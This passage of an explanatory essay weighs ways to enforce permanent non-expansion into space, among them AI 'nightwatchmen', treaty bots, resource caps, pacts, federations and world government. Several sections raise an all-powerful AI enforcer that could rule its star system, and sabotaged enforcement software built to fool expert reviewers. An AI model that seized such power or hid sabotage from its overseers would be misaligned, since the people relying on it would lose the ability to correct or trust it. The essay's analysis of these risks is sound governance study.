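Forethought proposes putting a stronger power in the same star system as the colonists, so that restraint does not depend on what they want. The proposal takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its territory. Forethought argues that between galaxies, such a government would have to prevent crimes locally rather than punish them afterwards, because news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbours, and each of them would prefer to leave the response to someone else.

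People would first agree on the nightwatchman's design and rules. They might wait until technology had nearly finished advancing, so that they knew what dangers to guard against. Every probe leaving the Solar System would then carry a nightwatchman, which would secure a decisive advantage in the new colony so that nobody there could overpower it. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligence. Any new superintelligence would have to be aligned with the nightwatchman or lack the means to interfere. The nightwatchman would let the colony send out its own probes only if each carried a copy of the nightwatchman and complied with any rules against racing, such as a limit on the energy used for speed. It would also look for work on weapons or experiments that could destroy other civilisations, and for the creation of suffering on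 an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

The nightwatchman could be useful to the colonists too. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to run computations that the other values. If the partner in Andromeda cheated, the partner on Earth would keep honouring the deal for about two million years before finding out. Nightwatchmen at both ends could monitor and enforce the deal. Forethought suggests they might also collect taxes for public goods, such as defence against aliens.

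If, after departure, everyone voted for a new prohibition or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the legitimate authorities would send updated rules to all the nightwatchmen. But the expansion of space will eventually cut the most distant settlements off from the centre, and they would then have to keep the last version they received. Forethought hopes that scientists will have found most of the dangers before anyone leaves.

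Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and, ideally, the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. One galaxy might then destroy itself, but the damage could not spread. Most of the lives in the universe's history may come after that point, so only a small fraction of people might ever live under surveillance. However, nobody would be left to stop a galaxy from creating suffering within its own borders.

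The surveillance would have to cover launches, superweapons and attempts to tamper with the nightwatchman. Forethought compares it with Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that would monitor every individual to prevent catastrophes, but hopes that watching large industrial sites would be enough. A few tax evaders would do little harm, but checks against an experiment that might destroy the universe would have to be extremely robust. Probes that were very slow or could not copy themselves would pose no threat and could travel without a guard. Nobody yet knows at what point a probe would become dangerous, and Forethought warns against launching first and sending nightwatchmen afterwards, since a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late.

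A single unguarded system could send out unguarded probes, so Forethought asks for 100% reliability, which a footnote explains as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. Forethought describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, which would need at least 10^15 nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each could have at most a one in 10^17 chance of failing in its working life. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and software with mathematical proofs of correctness may make such reliability possible, though it is not possible today. If the nightwatchmen were all identical, they would also share any flaw.

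Forethought would "probably oppose" the proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the agreed code. A nightwatchman that nobody in its star system can defeat could also rule that system, and Forethought would not trust any present government with such power. It does expect that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably narrow remits.

#### The proposal's origin in "AI 2040"

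Forethought took the proposal from a passing remark in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. The scenario recommends slowing AI research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the material on space out of the main scenario because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions for galaxies too strange.

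The nightwatchman in the supplement protects property by stopping colonies from seizing resources that belong to others, which assumes that space already has owners. A critical essay, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, describes the plan as a broad distribution of tradable claims, possibly with a waiting period before anyone may sell. The plan would in effect abolish the cosmic commons by dividing it up. But the supplement also raises the possibility of releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Each portion would have to stay empty until its release date, and guarding it would be much like enforcing non-expansion. If every date were ten times as far away as the one before, the tenth portion would open in ten billion years.

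The critic would prefer to divide space by distance, allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a future competition or civic process. An enforcer would then police a boundary that moved outward in steps. If the boundary stopped moving for good, the result would be permanent non-expansion.

Several people seem to have had the idea of a night watchman independently. Forethought credits an earlier comment by Avi Parrack and discussions at the Future of Humanity Institute. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022. The night watchman in that essay stays on Earth. A leading power or coalition would build it, perhaps under a treaty between the United States and China, to prevent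 invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences. It would also stop any country from launching probes to colonise space that it had claimed prematurely. The essay compares such claims to an imagined treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers land in Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, since the signatories could not speak for future people and would not have known what they were giving up.

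This comes closest of these proposals to a working mechanism for Hanson's ban, although the essay intends only a delay. The essay doesn't explain in detail how space would later open to claims. The night watchman's duties could change only by consensus among the major powers. If opening space required the same consensus, a single power could block expansion indefinitely, even if the world had never been persuaded to adopt a permanent ban.

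### A cap on what anyone may own

Stone worries most about disasters that could spread across a galaxy. Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a system for preventing such disasters might have to be in place before the first ship leaves. One option it describes is a network of superintelligences that observe everything in the galaxy, coordinating with one another but acting independently to avoid communication delays. Stone's later essay on the vulnerable universe adds the idea of policing resources instead of movement, through a cap.

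The reasoning is that a civilisation can cause a galactic disaster only if it is powerful enough. Some disasters, such as vacuum decay, might take the energy of one star or many to trigger. Scientists would work out the smallest quantity of resources that made any such disaster possible, and the law would forbid anyone to own that much. The limit might be one star system or a million. The enforcer would be exempt. It would own more than anyone else and could eliminate a civilisation that exceeded the limit. When it had nothing to enforce, it could use its wealth for moral purposes agreed on beforehand.

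The cap would not prevent disasters that need little energy. Stone gives self-replicating spacecraft and dangerous ideas as examples. The plan works only if these turn out to be harmless or impossible.

Civilisations could also get round the cap by pooling what they owned. If a disaster took the energy of 100 stars, two neighbours could cause it together under a limit of 99 stars each, whereas a hundred civilisations would have to conspire under a limit of one. Stone suggests that the enforcer oversee communications and draw the borders between territories, which would make it much more intrusive than one that only limited property. Some civilisations might want to merge for cultural reasons, and the enforcer would have to tell them apart from conspirators.

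Stone admits not knowing how the enforcer should spread its forces to respond quickly without becoming too weak to win. Suppose, for illustration, that every civilisation owns one star and that conquering a star takes ten times the resources needed to hold it. A force able to remove a violator would then need about ten stars' worth of resources nearby. If each force covers ten civilisations, the enforcer owns half of all the stars in use. If each covers ninety, the enforcer's share falls to a tenth, but its forces have farther to travel and violators have longer to prepare.

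An enforcer on that scale could probably cause the disasters that the cap is meant to prevent. Stone acknowledges this and suggests that a council might oversee the enforcer, but still worries about corruption and a "deep tension with free will". A civilisation's failure might be recoverable if the enforcer caught it before the civilisation had gathered enough energy to cause a disaster, but if the enforcer itself failed, nobody else would legally own enough energy to stop it.

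Stone also mentions a milder arrangement that separates surveillance from enforcement. A machine network built into every civilisation's infrastructure would look only for forbidden projects, delete any other data it collected, and raise the alarm if it found one. Somebody else would still have to respond, but the network would have too little power of its own to take control easily.

### Guarding a frontier without crossing it

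The four designs put the enforcer in different places, which affects what it has to watch and how bad a failure would be.

| Design | What somebody has to monitor | Who acts | What one failure could cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban at home (Hanson) | Everything at home that could launch a self-copying probe | The world government | The whole policy, if the colony survives and spreads |
| Obedient colonists (Bostrom) | The goals of each new colonist | The parent | A lineage with no wish to obey |
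| Nightwatchman (Forethought) | Industry, computing and departing probes in every system | The local nightwatchman | Unguarded colonies, or a disaster that reaches everyone |
| Ownership cap (Stone) | Resources, borders and alliances | The largest owner | A galactic disaster, if someone gathers enough energy |

Only Hanson's ban would stop expansion altogether. Bostrom and Forethought would let settlement continue indefinitely under rules, while Stone would limit how much each civilisation owned but not how many civilisations there were. In these three designs, the enforcer spreads too. It arrives with the first settlers, when they have only what their probe carried, and can stay stronger than them as the colony grows. A government that stays at home has a fixed supply of resources, so its advantage over an escaped colony shrinks as the colony grows.

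With Forethought's nightwatchmen, the frontier would close once people had settled every reachable star, because any further expansion would mean taking territory that already had a guard. Under a ban, the frontier would stay open, and the enforcer would have to keep enforcing it, for as long as anyone could reach the empty stars.

An authority committed to non-expansion might try to combine the two approaches by sending out nightwatchmen without settlers. Each would occupy an empty star system, use as little of it as possible and turn back whoever arrived. Whether this counts as restraint depends on the reason for the policy. People who oppose settlement because it might multiply suffering could accept an unmanned guard post at every star, but those who want the stars left untouched could not, because posting the guards would itself mean expanding to every star.

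The guards might also defect. In the earlier example, 1,000 powers each had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting per century, so the expected number of defections over a million years was 10, and catching 99% of them reduced it to 0.1. Suppose this takes 1,000 guards, and nobody polices them. For the guards to add no more than another 0.1 expected defections, each could have at most a one-in-100-million chance of defecting per century, a hundredth of the chance for each power. At that rate, the chance of unbroken restraint would be about 82%. If the guards were as likely to defect as the powers, they would add 10 expected defections, and restraint would almost certainly fail.

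## The case that many powers can hold to restraint together

An enforcer that nobody polices is itself a risk, so it is worth asking whether the powers could restrain one another without one. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could each keep competition from deciding the future: world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a defensive advantage so large that nobody has to keep up with their rivals.

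### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Nobody chose this outcome, and nobody with Stone Age technology could have organised a worldwide halt.

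A world government could have banned farming, and so could a league of tribes that acted together. With a strong enough defence, each band could have ignored the farmers and carried on as before. Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed, which gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

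The formula gives only a lower bound because a condition can hold without being enough. A world government might allow the competition to continue, or might fall apart after a million years, a small fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. Assadi offers no estimates. If the three probabilities were 60%, 70% and 50%, the bound would be 21%. To bring the bound under 1%, someone would have to put all three at about 20%, or be very confident that one particular condition will hold. Assadi mainly argues that few people have grounds for such confidence.

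The defensive condition can't ensure non-expansion. A strong defence protects only what a community already holds. The sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers who could not yet reach them, but it didn't stop farmers from filling the continents. A power with impregnable borders could likewise keep its own way of life while others took every empty star. If restraint can last only under a world government or strong coordination, the chance that it fails in the example above is at least 60% × 70%, or 42%.

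The 70% in that calculation is conditional, and it could be higher or lower depending on why states never formed a world government. They may have distrusted one another, which would also weaken a treaty, or they may not have needed a world government because their treaties worked.

### Why rivals fail to agree

Assadi's account of coordination draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of war. Two states that agreed on their chances of winning could divide the disputed territory in proportion to those chances, and both would do better than by fighting. Hot-headed or confused leaders may fail to reach such a bargain, but rational leaders can also fail because they have private information or cannot commit to keeping it.

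Private information is hard to share because sharing it can destroy its value. To prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the United States might have to expose the forces it would use. A ban on expansion would raise the same problem at every shipyard and factory, because each power would want proof that the others were not building probes, but none would want foreign inspectors to see everything else it was building. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing more, might one day let states disclose only what the bargain requires. Reliable lie detectors could help leaders prove their resolve, and artificial minds might be able to show one another their intentions. But technology might also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it would be a mistake to be extremely confident either way.

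Commitment would be a problem even if everyone knew everything. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and it accepts 60% of the disputed resources instead of fighting. Those resources make it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later. A non-expansion pact avoids the worst of this, since it gives nobody new territory. But its members will still grow at different rates within the limit, and a member that comes to dominate the others in a thousand years cannot prove today that it will keep its word then.

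Assadi describes two possible remedies. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing a climate treaty pay a large deposit, which they would lose if they broke its terms. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreement. Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design, and the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, showed in 2015 how hard that could be. Entrants had to write software that would look honest to expert reviewers but cheat in a nuclear inspection. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a state could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

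If treaty bots could defeat any of the powers that made them, those powers would have created a singleton by treaty. The order would stay multipolar if the bots only watched for launches and raised the alarm, because the members would still decide how to respond.

### How long punishment can wait

Game theorists usually model a pact with no authority above it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two powers choose whether to hold back or expand. If one expands while the other holds back, the one that expands receives the temptation payoff T and the other receives S. If both hold back, each receives R, and if both expand, each receives P. Because T > R > P > S, each power does better in that period by expanding, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual expansion.

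Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies players who follow a "grim" strategy of cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever. The discount factor δ is the weight a player gives to the next period relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues, in which case δ = 0.99 a year means the relationship is expected to last 100 years.

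Andres assumes that players see a defection as soon as it happens. Suppose instead that punishment begins only after L years. A power that always holds back receives R every year, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A power that defects receives T for L years and P from then on, worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as defection if R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L, which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

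With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. At δ = 0.99 a year, the condition holds for a delay of 68 years and fails at 69. With R and P fixed at these values, the longest delay that restraint could survive depends on patience and temptation as follows.

| Temptation payoff T | δ = 0.99 a year | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 68 years | 692 years | 6,931 years |
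| 20 | 11 years | 111 years | 1,112 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 20 years | 204 years |

A power that discounts the future a tenth as much each year can tolerate a delay about ten times as long. A large temptation greatly shortens the delay it can tolerate, and an unclaimed galaxy is a very large temptation. Even the most patient powers in the table could not sustain a pact across the Galaxy, where a signal may take 100,000 years to arrive. Powers that have all stayed in the Solar System are much better placed, because light crosses it in hours and most of the delay would come from the time taken to notice a violation. Non-expansion therefore helps keep delays short, which is one of the conditions it depends on.

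In other models, too, delay makes cooperation harder but not impossible. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues that players who observe each other late can still cooperate if they wait long enough before responding. Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, analyse a game of fixed length. Two players each have an agent at many locations, and the agents meet at one location after another in random order. An agent that sees a defection sends an alarm, which takes time to reach the rest of the network. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a large number of locations, their condition for cooperation holds if the delay is less than about 29% of the length of the game. A delay of 1,000 years would be ruinous for a pact meant to last 2,000 years but minor for one meant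 to last a million, if the members cared about the whole million.

Larger groups also have the problem that punishers lose something by punishing. In the simulations of *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022), punishers lose some of their payoff as soon as they detect a defector, but the defector is fined only later. The longer the delay, the less effective punishment becomes.

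Meeting the condition on δ also doesn't guarantee restraint, because everyone defecting is equally stable. Which outcome the powers reach depends partly on what they expect of one another. The condition doesn't include S because a player who is certain the other will cooperate need not worry about betrayal. In laboratory games, however, Andres found that people cooperated less when S was lower. Letting them talk beforehand raised cooperation but did not remove this effect, apparently because talking reduced their doubts without ending them.

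Such doubts would shorten the delay that a pact could survive. Suppose a power thinks it equally likely that its rival will follow the grim strategy or will defect from the start. Holding back is then the better choice only if

1 − δ^L ≤ (R − P)/(T − S).

With S = 0 and the other payoffs as before, the longest tolerable delay at δ = 0.99 falls from 68 years to 50. If being betrayed were disastrous, with S = −10, it would fall to 14. This is a reason for powers to build trust early, while none of them can yet launch a probe and misjudging a rival would do little harm.

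The model fails if the others can no longer punish a defector. A power that gained enough from its first few stars to resist everyone at home would receive T forever, and since T is greater than R, it would do better to defect however patient it was. The others could still deter it by holding a deposit that it could not take with it. At δ = 0.99, the gain from escaping punishment forever is (5 − 3)/0.01 = 200, while a lifetime of restraint is worth 3/0.01 = 300, so the deposit would have to equal two thirds of everything the power expected to receive by keeping its word. With T = 100, the gain would be 9,700, and no possible deposit would be large enough.

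It also fails for a power that values expansion itself, like the colonists Assadi describes in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, who only want to copy themselves. Such a power would rather everyone expanded than nobody did, so for it P is greater than R. The threat that others will respond by expanding therefore doesn't deter it.

That threat is a poor one anyway, because carrying it out would end the restraint the pact was meant to protect. The members need punishments that don't involve expansion, such as embargoes, confiscation or force against whatever the defector keeps at home. These would work best against a government with a large population in the Solar System, and worst against a small group that could leave with everything it cared about.

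### Commons without a ruler

People have often restrained one another without a ruler, though usually under easier conditions. In "The Tragedy of the Commons", the biologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only state control, or private property backed by the state, could stop people from overusing a shared resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often find other solutions. Assadi gives the example of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers agreed in the 1970s to limit licences and divided the fishery into numbered spots, spaced so that boats would not interfere with one another. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone fished the good and bad spots in turn. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Swiss and Japanese farmers have protected common land in similar ways for centuries.

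Ostrom's cases are strong evidence that people can sometimes govern a commons without a ruler, but much weaker evidence about interstellar space. Anyone who took another fisher's spot in Alanya was likely to meet its rightful user there, and cheating for a day gained them only that day's catch. Every fisher also received a share of the resource, whereas non-expansion gives nobody a share of what lies beyond the limit. And the fishers lived within a state that could have stopped any of them from seizing the whole fishery by force, a protection that sovereign powers lack.

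The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is closer to the case of sovereign rivals. Twelve countries signed it, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and seven of them claimed parts of the continent. The treaty froze those claims, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and gave its leading members the right to inspect one another's stations at any time. Argentina and Britain, whose claims overlap, went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but neither left the treaty. A protocol signed in 1991 added a ban on mining.

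This is a real success, but the temptation that members resisted was mostly political. Extracting minerals from beneath the Antarctic ice has never looked profitable, so the mining ban has cost them little. Their compliance shows very little about how states would behave if those minerals became the most valuable thing within reach. The ban would be harder to keep if mining became cheap, and from 2048 any of the treaty's leading members can call for a conference to review it.

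The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has been even easier to keep. It forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. No state has claimed the Moon, but none could have held it or gained much by trying. The treaty also protects the freedom to explore and use space, so it regulates expansion and sets no precedent for forgoing it. In 2015, once companies had taken an interest in asteroid mining, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract, and it maintains that the law is compatible with the treaty. Any member can withdraw with a year's notice.

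Assadi also cites the successful campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That campaign had to restrain a profitable industry, but companies could sell substitutes. All of these agreements had some way to make compliance tolerable, and a non-expansion pact would probably need one too. Better ways of using energy and matter within the Solar System might partly substitute for new stars, though they would do little for a power that always wanted more.

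### Federation as a middle course

A federation is between a pact and a ruler, since its members keep their own governments but give some powers to a common one. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney rejected interplanetary government as impractical. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, defends the idea against Deudney's criticism.

Deudney supports using space for science, asteroid defence and monitoring arms agreements, but opposes colonies, mining and large structures beyond Earth. According to Crawford's summary, he fears that rivals will fight over resources, that colonies will go to war with one another or with Earth, and that someone will use an asteroid as a weapon against a planet. Settlers might also evolve into beings that have little in common with humanity and could destroy it. Some passages appear to recommend permanently giving up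 the technology needed for expansion, but Deudney told Crawford that he wanted to postpone expansion for "at least the next several centuries".

Deudney thinks a world government with no outside enemies could remain a republic, because it would have no reason to concentrate military power. Once there were independent colonies, fear of them might turn it into a tyranny. Crawford points out that Alexander Hamilton had warned Americans of the same danger, that people under constant threat will give up freedom for safety. If Deudney is right, a humanity that stays home could manage with a much milder government than a humanity that has spread out. But even a mild government would need some way to stop colonists from leaving, and Deudney's argument about outside threats does not show how much coercion that would take.

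Crawford agrees that expansion without government would be dangerous, but proposes to bring each colony into a federation when it is founded. The central government would handle only what its members could not handle separately, and checks between the levels of government would make tyranny less likely. Federations can also grow, as the United States did when it began with thirteen states and later added thirty-seven, none of which has become totalitarian. Crawford acknowledges that the Civil War was a terrible exception to the peace among the states, but argues that there would have been more such wars without the union.

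The size of the Solar System need not stop many powers from holding to restraint together. Crawford borrows Deudney's idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes to travel between two places. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. By this measure, the Solar System is smaller than the thirteen original states. The comparison does not extend to the nearest star, where a question and its answer would take almost nine years.

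Crawford's federation would manage expansion, as the American one did while its population spread across a continent. The qualities he praises in it, especially its capacity to absorb new territory, don't help people who want territory left alone. But a federation could still adopt non-expansion as a law, which would keep its effective distances short.

Such a federation might not be multipolar. The federation would be a singleton, though one with checks on its power, if its central government could overrule a member that wanted to launch probes. If any member could refuse to obey, it would be a league with the weaknesses of a treaty. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. The Americans replaced that arrangement with a stronger central government, which suggests that a system between a league and a single state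 can be hard to maintain. Federation mainly offers a way to divide power inside a singleton.

### Restraint by shared values

If every power came to want restraint for its own reasons, there would be much less to enforce. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, offer one reason why that might happen. They suggest that nobody has seen signs of aliens, even if intelligent life is common, because exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation. Those that grow too fast would use up their resources and collapse, as Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest happened on Easter Island, while those that survive would grow slowly or stop. Human societies show both patterns, and they cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as intelligent people who did not expand exponentially.

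Growth runs into limits in space. A civilisation that wanted its resources to keep growing at 1% a year would have to spread faster than light once its territory passed 300 light-years in radius. A civilisation that foresaw this might learn, before spreading into space, to live on the resources it already had.

But a civilisation can be sustainable and still settle other stars. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that slow growth would leave humanity able to colonise the Galaxy, so their argument supports slow expansion much better than non-expansion. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright and colleagues add that the theory lacks a mechanism that would apply to every civilisation at all times. A society that reached its limits might slow down instead of collapsing. If it did collapse, others could still launch ships, because civilisations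 around different stars would be largely independent.

Settlers could fill the Galaxy even if they launched ships very rarely. Wright and colleagues suppose that each colony sends out one ship every 10,000 years, at about 30 kilometres a second, with a range of some 30 light-years. In their model, settlers fill the Galaxy in at most a billion years, because the natural motion of the stars keeps bringing new systems within reach. The colonies don't need growing populations or a pressing reason to leave. The first Europeans to settle the Americas, for example, were small groups with various social and political motives, and overcrowding was not the main one. Sustainable colonies might even fill the Galaxy sooner than reckless ones, because they would last long enough to keep launching.

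In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that even cautious civilisations would have a motive to launch interstellar probes. Ivliev is replying to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued that civilisations guided by rational AI would give up galactic expansion if its main attraction was prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that they would give up on empires, but thinks a rational civilisation would still want backups. Once AI systems could run and repair industry in space without supplies from home, it could use little energy to send small probes carrying its knowledge and genomes to other stars. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10^13 joules. A civilisation using 10^16 watts, the lower end of the range Ivliev considers, uses that much in less than a hundredth of a second.

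Ivliev expresses the motive as

pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. Because c is tiny, almost any concern for survival is enough. Ivliev concludes that non-expansion is unstable as a universal explanation for the absence of aliens, since a small minority with different values could seed a large region by itself.

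The conclusion is stronger for civilisations that have never met than for the members of a pact. The inequality leaves out what other powers might do in response. Let r be the share of the risk that a forbidden probe would remove, and s the expected cost of the sanctions it would bring. The motive to launch then becomes

rpV > c + s.

A pact could make s large even if probes were cheap. It could also make r small by setting the limit wide enough to allow backups around a few nearby stars, under common supervision. Neither measure would deter a faction that expected to escape detection, and a 10-kilogram probe might be easy to hide. But a power that wanted only insurance would have little reason to break a pact that already allowed backups.

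Agreement could also come from moral convergence. Assadi gives three reasons why people's unselfish values might grow more alike. Many apparent disagreements about values may be disagreements about facts, which better evidence could settle. If there are objective moral truths, future people may discover them, as they discover the laws of physics. And even if morality depends on our attitudes, careful reflection might lead most people to similar attitudes. Assadi thinks this is possible but less likely than convergence would be if there were objective moral truths, because people might start from different values or reflect on them differently.

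Shared values would solve the coordination problem, but they would lead to restraint only if they favoured it. Powers that all wanted as many happy lives as possible would cooperate in settling every galaxy, and even powers that converged on an objective moral truth might find that it didn't require restraint. Someone who put the chance of convergence at 50%, and the chance that the shared values would then favour permanent restraint at 10%, should put the chance of restraint by this route at only 5%.

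Agreement about facts is more promising because it would not require the powers to want the same things. If physicists showed that settling other stars was very likely to cause a disaster that would destroy everyone, R would be far above P even for powers with different values. The remaining danger would come from powers that doubted the finding or thought their own colony would be safe.

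## The case that a permanent enforcer is the greater danger

A singleton could stop such powers without persuading them. Some writers think creating one would be unwise even if it worked. They accept that competition among many powers can do great harm, but they think societies can usually recover from it, whereas an authority with no rivals could make a mistake that nobody could undo. Several also expect competition to turn out better than Bostrom and Alexander fear.

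### How rivals correct mistakes

Bostrom, who sees large advantages in a good singleton, also gives the basic argument against one: "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a state goes bad, the presence of other states limits the damage, but a singleton would have no other states around it. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Neighbours may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and inventions made elsewhere may reach it. Reformers can point to a better-run country as a model.

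Rivals are useful less because they prevent mistakes than because they help to end them. Suppose that a good society turns bad at a rate of b per century, and a bad one recovers at a rate of r per century. Over a long enough period, it is bad for a fraction

b / (b + r)

of the time. A state with healthy neighbours might turn bad about once in ten centuries (b = 0.1) and recover in about one (r = 1), so it would be bad 9% of the time. A singleton that turned bad only a tenth as often (b = 0.01) but took 100 centuries to recover (r = 0.01) would be bad half the time. If it could never recover, the chance that it was still good would fall to 37% after 100 centuries and 0.005% after 1,000. This is the harm in lock-in, where a set of rules or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. Even a small chance of going bad is enough, given time, unless that chance itself keeps shrinking.

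Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could protect itself by keeping a variety of societies within it. People could then leave a badly run region or copy a better one. But this variety would correct the regions' mistakes and not the singleton's own, since no region could overtake or overthrow an authority able to defeat every internal threat. It would help even less with a ban on expansion, because the ban would have to cover every region, and none could try settling another star and show the others what happened.

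A better reply is to give the enforcer a narrow remit. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy, since a superintelligent machine might guarantee security and otherwise go almost unnoticed. An enforcer that did not run the economy could not ruin it through bad planning. But it could still enforce a rule that turned out to be wrong, and it would need enough power to defeat anyone who tried to change the rule by force.

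### Why a tyranny without rivals might last

The economist Bryan Caplan studied the worst kind of singleton in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it controls every important part of life, as Stalin's did in the Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. The main totalitarian governments did not last long. In *What the Future Holds*, a 2005 preview of the chapter, he notes that Hitler's regime fell in war after less than 13 years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

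Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can outlive its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, those leaders have to learn about them to avoid falling dangerously behind militarily, and what they learn weakens their faith in the regime. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that the Soviet system could have lasted if its leaders had not stopped believing in it. He thinks a totalitarian regime with no freer country to compare itself with or compete against might last for 1,000 or even 10,000 years.

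Caplan adds that this would be true whether one totalitarian government ruled the world or several shared it. A multipolar order is therefore safer only if some of its members stay free.

The historical evidence is thin, because there have been only a few totalitarian regimes, nearly all of them in one century. Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if Soviet research into life extension had succeeded. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, mentioned Anders Sandberg's finding that rulers often lose power well before they die, so longer lives would prolong their regimes only moderately. Caplan replied that this is much less true of fully totalitarian rulers. The only exception he could think of was Pol Pot in Cambodia, and it took a Vietnamese invasion to remove him.

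An enforcer of non-expansion might watch shipyards and leave everything else alone, so it would not have to be totalitarian. Caplan is much less worried about governments that are merely authoritarian, since people have lived meaningful lives under them for most of history, but he worries about what a world government might become. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he sees fascism and communism as movements that persuaded people that only great sacrifices could avert a grave danger, and he fears that new dangers could be used to justify worldwide surveillance. A campaign for permanent surveillance to prevent a cosmic disaster would closely fit that pattern, even if the disaster was real.

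Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. If the risk is constant, Caplan's figure is about 0.5% a century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. However, 80,000 Hours means regimes that last many millennia, and it doubts that most long-lasting tyrannies would be perpetual.

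Neither estimate covers a world that has already built an enforcer, where the risk is presumably higher. The estimate from 80,000 Hours is low because a totalitarian regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, against resistance from everyone else. People who built an enforcer would have deliberately created that dominance and much of the entrenchment, so a would-be tyrant would only need to capture it.

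### Decay and comfortable decline

A world government could also do great harm without being cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson points out that many complex systems become worse at adapting as they age. Programmers add features to software haphazardly until every part depends on every other, and each further change becomes harder. Reorganising the code gains them time, but they almost always end up replacing it. Legal systems grow tangled too, though the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall.

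By contrast, biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving. A likely reason is that newcomers replace the members that decay, and a world government would have no newcomers to replace it. Hanson does not claim to know which group global governance belongs to. He asks whether keeping the system very simple and modular would be enough, which is another version of the narrow remit. A single prohibition is about as simple as a law can be, but enforcing it would grow more complicated, because each new way to build or hide a probe would require a new kind of inspection.

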